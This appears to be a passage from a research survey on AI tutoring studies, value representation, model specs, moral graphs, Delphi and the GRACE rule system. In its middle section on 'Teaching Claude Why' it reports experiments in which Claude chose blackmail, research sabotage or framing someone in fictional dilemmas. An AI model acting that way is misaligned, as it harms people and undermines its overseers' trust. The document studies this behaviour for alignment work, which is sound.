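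*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond experiments to ordinary coursework. The study analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

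To check whether students had simply become more efficient, the researchers examined a college placement test with similar questions. Response times for word problems fell only when students were unsupervised. The researchers then looked at about 6,700 answers that students gave to randomly assigned questions under supervision, after a chance to practise. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. For a question that 60 percent of students used to get right, this would mean a drop to about 53 percent.

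Without supervision, the same odds rose by 85 percent. A college that saw only the unsupervised results would have concluded that its students were getting better at word problems.

The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the study-time data and test data came from different students. The estimated fall in the odds is also imprecise, ranging from 2 to 44 percent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of a change in teaching or the student population that would lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones on the same kind of problem.

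### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of the Turkish result, even though the students who could use ChatGPT had unrestricted access. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

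About half of those who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work for them. The second group's essays were better while they had AI, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without it a week later. Students allowed to use AI also broke the rules more often during the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

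Another way to improve an AI tutor is to change what students practise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors* reports on a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, with results for 770 students. All had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a substantial effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

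The algorithm used evidence beyond right and wrong answers. Beginners' code rarely works at the first attempt, often because of a typing error, so a standard model would have rated them as never mastering anything. A language model therefore estimated how many serious attempts each student had made. It also assessed whether they had asked the chatbot to explain an idea or just to give the answer.

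Students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 56th percentile. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* equates this with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion relies on estimates from other subjects and countries. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some experience gained almost nothing. Students with personalised sequences completed about as many problems as the other students, but spent more time and made more attempts on them.

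*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones. Its 2,383 participants spent an hour being tutored for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, or watching unrelated videos. The tutor was either one of 13 AI systems, using text chat, or a human expert on a video call. On new questions afterwards, people tutored by AI gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos and 0.6 points less than those with human tutors (90 percent confidence interval from 2.2 points less to 1 point more).

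The researchers counted AI and human tutoring as equivalent if the whole interval lay within 4.1 points of zero. That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over unrelated videos, but the interval is much narrower. They established equivalence for the quantitative section on its own, but not for the verbal section. They measured scores only on the day of the tutoring. They had no group that practised GRE questions without a tutor, so an hour of practice may explain part of the tutors' success.

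### Why the results differ

The table gives the main effects in standard deviations. The scales aren't identical, because the StudentBench figure uses the standard deviation of people's gains and the others use the standard deviation of their scores.

| Trial | What the comparison group did | When the test took place | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practised with textbooks and notes | Same session | −0.19 |
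| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practised with textbooks and notes | Same session | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved the same problems without AI | Same session | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studied and wrote without AI | Same session | +0.27 |
| Taipei course | Used the same chatbot with a fixed sequence | End of a five-month course | +0.15 |
| Northcutt and colleagues, all AI tutors | Watched unrelated videos | Same session | +0.38 |

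Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. The trial in Turkey compared AI with an ordinary practice session, while StudentBench compared it with an hour without any studying. The Taipei figure measures the benefit of personalised sequences and doesn't show whether students with the chatbot learned more than they would have without it.

The guardrails explain the difference between the two Turkish chatbots, but not why undergraduates with unrestricted ChatGPT did well. The task is a more likely explanation. Students learn to solve equations largely by solving them, so a chatbot that supplies the solution takes away the practice. A student can learn how carbon capture works from a good explanation, and writing the essay was only part of the task. Contractor and Reyes see a similar pattern across 13 randomised experiments. AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations on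 average, and losses often occurred where it could do the practice for the learner.

This explanation is plausible but not settled. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that AI's effect did not differ significantly by type of task, length of study or how learning was measured. These categories may be too broad to show the relevant difference, because "problem solving" covers both a student who copies and one who asks for a hint.

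Duration is the least understood factor, because most of these tests took place within an hour or so of the help. Over several months, a student might learn to use a chatbot well, as the GPT Tutor group seemed to be doing, or come to depend on it.

### What a good exam leaves out

An exam taken without AI showed harm that neither practice scores nor students' own opinions had shown, so it is a much better proxy for learning than either. But it doesn't measure everything a good tutor tries to achieve. A student who struggles with a question for ten minutes and then gives up gets the same mark as one who skips it immediately. Liu and colleagues detected the difference only because they recorded skipping separately.

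StudentBench shows that two reasonable measures of teaching can give very different results. Expert tutors who compared the AI systems' lesson plans and practice problems strongly preferred those from Anthropic's models. Yet some systems that the experts rated poorly raised GRE scores as much as human tutors did. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped, since on the quantitative section they were associated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains. If the purpose is a higher GRE score next week, the gains should probably count for more than the experts' opinion, but GRE questions aren't enough to judge which system taught better when students are also meant to learn how to plan their own studies.

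In Biesta's terms, most of these exams measure only qualification. Better exams could measure more, for example by having students criticise a flawed proof. But an exam can't easily show whether a student will check a dubious claim when she isn't being marked, or whether she regards the mathematics she has learned as her own.

### Turning other concerns into scores

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover more of these concerns. It lists 48 specific risks in 11 categories, drawn from research on learning. The risks include depending on the tutor to decide what is true, losing ownership of one's learning, and receiving biased or one-sided claims. In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. An unsafe tutor replies that x is 5 and shows every step, which is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to work out.

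To test for these risks, the researchers turned ordinary questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry into requests likely to provoke bad tutoring. Some were single messages, and others were conversations of five to eight turns in which the student pushed increasingly hard. Three LLM judges labelled each response, and the majority decided whether it was unsafe. A model's harm rate is the share of its responses judged unsafe.

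The average harm rate in the category covering excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment was 17.7 percent for single messages and 77.8 percent for conversations. Hazra and colleagues conclude that longer conversations make tutors worse. But the conversations used different questions from the single messages and were designed to escalate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The rates also don't measure how often tutors cause harm in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that another model had judged risky. Most of the 11 models they tested were small or old by 2026 standards.

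The test also had no students, which is a more basic problem because dependence develops in a student over weeks. The judges could only label replies that seemed likely to encourage it. Suppose two students ask a tutor to confirm an answer. One has already checked it by substitution and wants to move on, while the other asks after every line because she doesn't trust herself. Replying "Yes, that's right" is harmless for the first student but may make the second more dependent. A judge who sees only the latest exchange would have to label both replies the same way.

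Ownership raises a similar problem. A student may still feel that an essay is hers after a tutor has suggested its structure, if she argued with the suggestion and changed it. The final exchange may not show that she did. The benchmark can hardly test for one-sided accounts, because its questions come from three subjects in which most school problems have a single right answer. One-sided accounts matter more when a student asks whether a strike was justified.

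### The values in a model's choices

A tutor's replies to such questions depend partly on its underlying model's preferences. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) measured these for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A panel of experts in fields such as education and computer science identified 48 principles for AI in teaching, and 23 experts rated their importance. They agreed on 29, including all seven principles about how people learn, such as tolerance for mistakes and time for deep learning, but none of the four about emotions and the senses.

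Autenrieth then wrote three short scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. GPT-5.1 had to choose between every possible pair of the 144 scenarios, ten times each. A statistical model converted these choices into a utility score for each scenario, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that GPT-5.1 prefers scenario x to scenario y is:

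P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.32, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x over y about 84 percent of the time. Scores of this kind correctly predicted which scenario GPT-5.1 preferred in 92.8 percent of pairs. If GPT-5.1 preferred a to b and b to c, it also nearly always preferred a to c.

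GPT-5.1's responses mostly matched the experts' views where the experts agreed with one another. Its responses also showed clear preferences where the experts disagreed, for example for emotional responsiveness. Of the 17 experts who considered emotional support in more detail, only one preferred that the AI provide it directly. Eight wanted the AI to recognise stress and refer the student to a person, and eight thought both approaches were important, depending on the context.

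This method can't record the answer "it depends on the context". The utility score summarises many forced choices between two scenarios but leaves out the circumstances that would change those choices. Those eight experts presumably had circumstances in mind, such as whether a student was upset about one bad mark or had been struggling for months. GPT-5.1 may also treat a distressed student differently from how it chooses between two scenarios a researcher describes.

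The two projects also show why a score for one-sidedness needs to be accompanied by reasons. Autenrieth found that GPT-5.1 rejects false balance, meaning it prefers not to present a weak position as the equal of a strong one. SafeTutors lists one-sided claims as a risk. A tutor that gives only one answer is avoiding false balance if the question is whether vaccines cause autism, but is being one-sided if the question is whether voting should be compulsory. The difference depends on the evidence and on whether reasonable people still disagree, and neither a harm rate nor a utility score contains that information.

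Both sets of scores are therefore also proxies. The written lists behind them come closer to representing the values, because a teacher can read "loss of ownership of learning", ask what it means for a particular student and object to how a judge applied it. The scores can help teachers find conversations worth reading. But if a company trains a tutor to lower its harm rate, the tutor may learn to avoid what the judges label as encouraging dependence, and its students may still depend on it just as much.

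## Written principles and the moral graph

A developer can also give the tutor a list of principles instead of turning the list into a score. Language models follow instructions in ordinary words, and those instructions can include reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither preferences nor plain text can represent values reliably, and that AI systems need a more structured alternative.

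### What a ranking leaves out

Economists and AI researchers usually represent what a person wants as a preference ordering, which ranks A above B and B above C. A utility function does the same with numbers. Neither records the reasons behind the ranking. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ordering whether she is ambitious or is giving in to pressure from her family.

Suppose one group wants less content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, while another wants more because abuse threatens dignity and safety. Each group can answer the other's reason, for instance by asking whether abuse drives people out of the argument. A system that stores only the groups' opposite rankings treats the dispute like a difference in taste. It also can't represent the rejection of slavery as moral progress, because it records the change like any other shift in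 preferences.

Some economists try to correct preferences by excluding choices made under addiction, or by asking what a person would want with full information. But somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and the preference ordering doesn't help with that.

Edelman and colleagues accept that preferences could encode reasons by covering detailed situations, but consider this impractical. For example, Lena, who promised to help a friend move house, can rank helping above staying in if the friend has to leave by evening, and below it if the landlord has allowed another week. This ordering gives the right answer both times, but 20 yes-or-no facts produce about a million possible situations, and Lena would need a ranking for each.

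In practice, a system would learn from a sample of choices and guess the rest. This is risky because the same choices can fit different reasons, which can lead to different choices elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

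This supports the case against relying on preferences alone. But the missing reasons came from plain text, which Edelman and colleagues also distrust.

### The take-home exam

They object to text that has no rules about what counts as a value or how values relate to one another. In their example, an assistant has instructions to be helpful to users, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, which would help the student pass. It could refuse, which might help the student learn. Or it could explain the concepts and leave the questions to the student.

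All three responses fit the word "helpful". The instruction doesn't define how helpfulness relates to learning, honesty or the student's right to decide. Edelman and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore relies on patterns from its training and may not treat the next student the same way. If it does something harmful, its developers can't easily tell which principle it misinterpreted. They may add another rule, but rules interact in ways that are hard to predict. For instance, telling a system to "be safe" might make it refuse to give any medical advice.

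A better instruction might be: "Don't do exam questions for students, because teachers use exams to find out what students can do alone." This rules out handing over the answers. But if the teacher has set an exam on how well students work with AI, the reason no longer applies and the assistant can help, which a bare ban would wrongly prevent. The assistant would still need judgement to decide how much of a method it may explain. Edelman and colleagues establish a risk that models will answer such requests inconsistently, but they don't measure how large it is.

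They exempt law from the criticism, since legal systems combine their texts with precedents and procedures for interpretation. This exemption weakens their case against text in general, because AI companies' written principles now include some structure too.

### Principles with reasons attached

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

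Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises some of the Spec's five core values. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. The Spec also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions, in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

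The Spec gives reasons for some of its guidance. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, because this fails people in cases they didn't anticipate. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because this takes away their agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

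Under the chain of command, a school that runs its own assistant can forbid exam answers, and a student can't override the ban. On a general chatbot, no school has set that rule, and the values conflict. Answering would fulfil the student's request, explaining would support the student's agency, and refusing would uphold the norms of exams. The email passage suggests warning the student and then respecting the choice, but cheating also affects the teacher and the other students. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

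Anthropic's constitution for Claude also describes how the model should behave, but Mowshowitz thinks it puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while the Spec puts more on rules of action. Li and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind the constitution as the idea that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. The opposing hypothesis is that values are too vague to control behaviour in new situations, and that more detailed rules would work better.

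A practical advantage of written principles is that people without technical training can read, criticise and revise them. Mowshowitz, for example, compared the old and new versions of the Spec and objected that OpenAI had removed "love humanity" as if the change were a matter of style.

### Whether the reasons carry over

Training determines how closely a model follows such a document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several sets of examples and counted how often it took the unethical option afterward.

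| Added training examples | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Claude refuses in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Claude refuses in similar dilemmas and reasons more about ethics | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | 1% |
| Claude advises people who face a dilemma of their own | about 1% |

Claude behaved well in every example in the second and third rows, so the better result came from how it explained its choice. The result for advice in the last row is more surprising, because those conversations looked quite different from the test and Kutasov and colleagues needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as in the row above. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

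To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each draft reply to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 percent. The rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

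Li and colleagues isolated the effect of giving reasons more carefully. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that added reasons, and one that added more detailed subrules and was about as long as the version with reasons. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. On one model, the rate of such misuse was 20 percent with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. On another, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent. Both additions improved behaviour overall, so the study also provides some evidence for detailed rules.

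OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. The company trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI, and the choice of documents made no substantial difference in realistic tests of chat and of tasks the model carried out itself. OpenAI's documents and model differed from Anthropic's, so both companies' results can be right, but success may depend heavily on such details.

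In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in another Anthropic team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found methods that carried over to their tests, but they acknowledged that those tests covered a limited set of failures. Their success doesn't show that most such training works.

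None of these experiments involved teaching. A model could learn why blackmail is wrong and still give students too much help. The best evidence that written reasons can improve a tutor is still the TutorMoments result, in which detailed instructions made models better at challenging students.

### Interviews about what matters

Edelman and colleagues instead propose a thick model of value, a representation with rules about what counts as a value and how values relate to and justify one another. They compare these rules to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. One rule might exclude anything that is only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. Another might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, as respect for the other person could by explaining when honesty should come before tact.

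They hope this would stop values from losing their meaning inside companies. In their example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors.

Some researchers represent reasons in formal logic. Edelman and colleagues instead use an interview method called moral graph elicitation as their main case study. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who all later worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, tried the method with 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what she should do. Another was about a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about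 the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked people what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and many began with a rule or slogan. If someone wrote that abortion is murder, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protected, when the person had followed it, or who they admired for living by it. It kept returning to what the person paid attention to when making such a choice.

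Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by these objects of attention, excluding any that are only instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend checks whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second check reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

GPT-4 then wrote a values card, which the participant could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Some participants wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, because of the Bible, and ended up with cards that listed considerations such as chances for her to consult mentors with more life experience. Others wanted ChatGPT to help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda. These preferences conflict, but a single reply could follow both cards. 97 percent of participants arrived at a card.

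### From cards to a graph

The next stage compared the cards. GPT-4 described the moral context of each question in a short phrase, such as "When advising someone in distress". It also grouped cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other, and wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

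One value counts as "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance the old one with other concerns. For example, participants agreed that it was wiser to help people articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labelled it with the context. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for each context, they used PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

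Suppose in one context, people judge value D wiser than A, B and C, and value E wiser than D. D has three arrows pointing to it and E has one, so counting arrows ranks D first. In a simplified PageRank, each value gets 1 point plus 85 percent of the score of every value with an arrow pointing to it. A, B and C have 1 point each, D has 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and E has 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. E ranks first because it was judged wiser than D, which was itself judged wiser than three other values.

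Klingefjord and colleagues think this lets experience count without anyone choosing experts in advance. In 60 of the abortion interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is suggestive, but it concerns one value, which came up in only about 13 of those interviews.

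The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1 percent of participants felt it represented them well. The researchers also showed participants their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought the placement was fair. About 75 percent said they had gained respect for other participants. The method also scored higher on survey questions like these than Pol.is, a platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. An earlier project had used Pol.is to collect principles for an AI from the public, including that the AI "should be fun".

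### Is "wiser" another proxy?

The votes are a proxy in the same sense as a click or a survey answer. The target is wisdom, but the method counts how many people think a character in a short story became wiser. By the researchers' definition, people would have to learn to choose by the new value before they could tell that they no longer needed the old one, but participants only read about someone doing so.

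Still, the votes measure their target more directly than most of the proxies that recommenders use. A click on an article about abortion reveals almost nothing about how the reader thinks an adviser should treat a frightened girl. A values card addresses that question, and a critic can read it, find the context in which it applies and argue that another value is wiser.

The graph can also be fragile. In the example above, E's lead depends on a single arrow, and removing it lowers E's score from 4.02 to 1. The real graph's 100 arrows connect fewer than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, although many of those pairs wouldn't be worth comparing. PageRank assumes that if E is wiser than D and D is wiser than A, then E is wiser than A. The researchers say this seems to hold over one such step and needs more testing.

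The graph also loses some of the reasoning behind it. Each story gives a reason why one value improves on another, but the formal definition of the graph includes only the people, questions, contexts, values and arrows. Without its story, an arrow shows that one value was ranked above another but not why, which is the flaw Edelman and colleagues criticise in preferences. Keeping the stories alongside the arrows would be an easy improvement, but the graph still wouldn't record whether voters agreed with the reason in the story or had another one.

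A deeper problem is that the definition of a value excludes some moral claims. Someone who says that abortion is murder is making a claim about what the girl may do to another being. If the claim is true, it is a strong normative reason, whatever an adviser pays attention to. The interviewer treats it as a slogan and looks for something more personal behind it. That helps people with opposing views agree on how to talk to the girl, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about abortion.

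The best defence of this rule is that the girl asked for advice, and people can agree on how to advise her without agreeing about abortion. People who began with ideological statements were also as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. But a rule that turns "abortion is murder" into advice about mentors is less neutral than a rule of grammar.

### How much the interviewing model contributes

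GPT-4 interviewed the participants, wrote the cards, decided which ones to compare, named the contexts and wrote the stories. It was instructed to make each change of values sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who voted yes may have been responding to a persuasive story. A simple check would be to give other participants a story in which the character moves between the same two values in the opposite direction. If most of them also voted yes, the votes would reflect how persuasive the stories were.

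Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts of how people's values changed. Edelman and colleagues give a similar warning about plain text. After a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what a person would have said unprompted from what they accepted at the model's suggestion. That applies to these interviews too, and participants' approval doesn't rule it out, because someone may sincerely endorse a well-written card that describes values more thoughtful than the ones they live by.

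An interview can also change people for the better. Someone who starts with a slogan and realises that she cares about the girl having good advisers has learned something about her own values. The researchers want to encourage this kind of reflection. But the graph records what people think after talking to GPT-4, and a different model might lead them to different conclusions.

Klingefjord and colleagues had participants choose from a mixture of cards written for their own question and for the other two. Participants picked cards from their own question 38.2 percent of the time and cards from the others 38.3 percent of the time. The researchers count this as a success and conclude that the values apply to new situations. The result may also reflect GPT-4's style, if the cards are so general that they fit almost any request for advice. That would undermine the claim that the cards give more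 specific guidance than ordinary written principles.

### From the graph to a working system

Neither paper reports a recommender or tutor in public use built on a thick model of value. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated the graph in a conversation about a child who didn't want to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders. GPT-4 looked up suitable cards and used them to write its replies to one of the researchers, who played the parent. The team had not yet tested a model trained on the graph, and didn't know whether users would prefer one.

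Training on the graph could also discard much of what the interviews collected. The researchers suggest finding the top value for each context and having people or an LLM judge rate how well each reply follows it. Another option is to turn the graph into pairs of better and worse replies. In both cases, the model would learn from ratings or preferences without the reasons behind them. If the model instead looked up the cards during a conversation, it would have their wording available, as it does with a written constitution that it reads before replying.

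A values card is also text that needs interpretation. Suppose a tutor with a moral graph receives the request for take-home exam answers. If it labels the context "When a student is under pressure", the top card might focus on relieving the student's anxiety. It could just as accurately label the context "When the work will be graded", and then the top card might be about what the student can do alone. The graph ranks values by wisdom within each context, but a language model still has to decide which context applies.

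## Systems that represent moral reasons

Moral graphs and written principles leave a language model to work out how a reason applies. Other researchers have built separate programs for moral judgement. The Allen Institute for AI released a much-discussed early one, Delphi, in October 2021. Users typed a short description of an action, and Delphi answered with a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

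### Delphi and the prediction of verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by online workers. On new examples, Delphi's answers matched the workers' 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3. The score depends on the number of categories used. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gives Delphi's accuracy as 80.4 percent with three categories (good, discretionary and bad) and 94.5 percent when good and discretionary are combined.

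Delphi's verdicts often changed when a morally relevant detail did. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote 259 such situations for a later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. When they added a detail to a simple action, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's.

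Other answers suggested that Delphi did not grasp the reasons. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's own researchers found it poor at judging unlawful acts. For example, it accepted being in a hurry as a reason for running a red light. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Delphi also rejected 1.3 percent of about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, most often for poor or homeless people. The rate fell to 0.2 percent when the statements said that people "should have" the right.

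Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that averaging people's verdicts can't produce ethics. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come close because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no answer that can be measured this way, and the majority view may be a prejudice, as it is towards the Roma in parts of Europe. People overcome prejudices partly by arguing about them, but a bare verdict gives them no reasons to dispute and nobody to hold responsible. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw a comparison with mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it could do arithmetic.

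Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's judgements and doesn't prescribe what anyone should do. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements and later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns. This is a fair defence of Delphi as research, but it doesn't cover some later uses. Other researchers used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful acts in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose each new sentence of a story from five candidates. These projects used a prediction of what mostly white, educated American workers would say as a standard for another program's behaviour.

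The 2025 article also describes a hybrid version that makes some of the reasoning visible. It splits a description such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts based on ten written principles, including one against killing. It then looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) credits such hybrids with more consistent verdicts and better results on deliberately tricky cases.

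### Rules, priorities and defeat

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty presents a logic that starts from reasons instead of verdicts. He treats a reason as a default rule that links a fact to an action the fact supports. A theory in this logic consists of a set of facts, a set of default rules and a priority ordering of the rules.

A fact triggers a rule if it matches the rule's condition. Two triggered rules conflict if nobody can do both of the things they support. In a conflict, the rule with higher priority defeats the other, and a person ought to do what the undefeated rules support.

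Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use a standard example from moral philosophy. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. Two default rules apply:

- **Promise:** if you have promised to meet someone, meet them.
- **Rescue:** if a child near you is in danger, help the child.

The facts trigger both rules, but you can't follow both. The rescue rule has priority, so it defeats the promise rule and you ought to save the child. The promise is still a reason, although a weaker one. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that it can explain why you feel you should apologise to your friend even though you did the right thing. A system that stored only a high score for saving the child would have no record of that reason to apologise.

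Horty's logic also allows rules that switch off other rules. One such rule could switch off the rescue rule when a lifeguard has reached the child and needs everyone else to stay out of the water. The rescue rule then can't defeat anything, so you ought to go to dinner. This changes the outcome without adjusting a weight or a priority. Similarly, the landlord's extra week could switch off Lena's reason to help her friend move on Saturday.

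### How GRACE learns a reason

GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses a version of this logic to constrain an AI system's actions. A moral module stores the rules and works out which types of action they permit. The AI system then chooses the permitted action that best serves its own goal, and a guard blocks any action that isn't of a permitted type.

Jahn and colleagues give the example of an imaginary AI therapist that begins with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule has priority. The rules contain variables, so the rule about wishes covers any wish a patient expresses.

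A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The module identifies the patient's location as private, which triggers the first rule. Since an effective call for help would reveal the location, the therapist does nothing.

A moral advisor, such as a human supervisor or a committee, then corrects the system by stating what it did, what it should have done and why. Here, the therapist did nothing but should have reported the danger, because the harm was foreseeable. The module finds no existing rule linking foreseeable harm to reporting, so it adds one and ranks it above every rule that the message triggered, in this case only the privacy rule. If the reporting rule had already existed, the module would have needed only the new ranking. A negative reward would have marked doing nothing as bad without recording why.

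Next, the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. The reporting rule now defeats the privacy rule, but it also conflicts with the rule about wishes. Nobody has ranked these two rules, because the earlier message contained no wish. The module therefore permits either reporting the danger or staying silent, and leaves the choice to the AI system. This is a serious weakness, since the hardest moral decision in the example goes to the component that pursues the system's ordinary goal. A safer design would refer such conflicts to a person, with a cautious default for emergencies.

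The module also draws a general ranking from a single case. Suppose another patient plans to walk home in the rain without a coat. If the module counts a likely cold as foreseeable harm, it would require the therapist to report it, even though reporting it reveals where the patient is. An advisor who objected couldn't rank privacy above reporting, because that would contradict the earlier correction. The module would need a narrower rule about serious harm. Corrections can teach it distinctions like this, but only after someone notices the mistake.

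Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish norms, which conduct either meets or violates, from values, which conduct can serve to varying degrees. GRACE uses its moral rules as norms and the therapist's goal as a value. Sileno and Zurek warn that strict conditions may be incomplete or outdated and can exclude very valuable behaviour, so somebody has to keep reviewing them.

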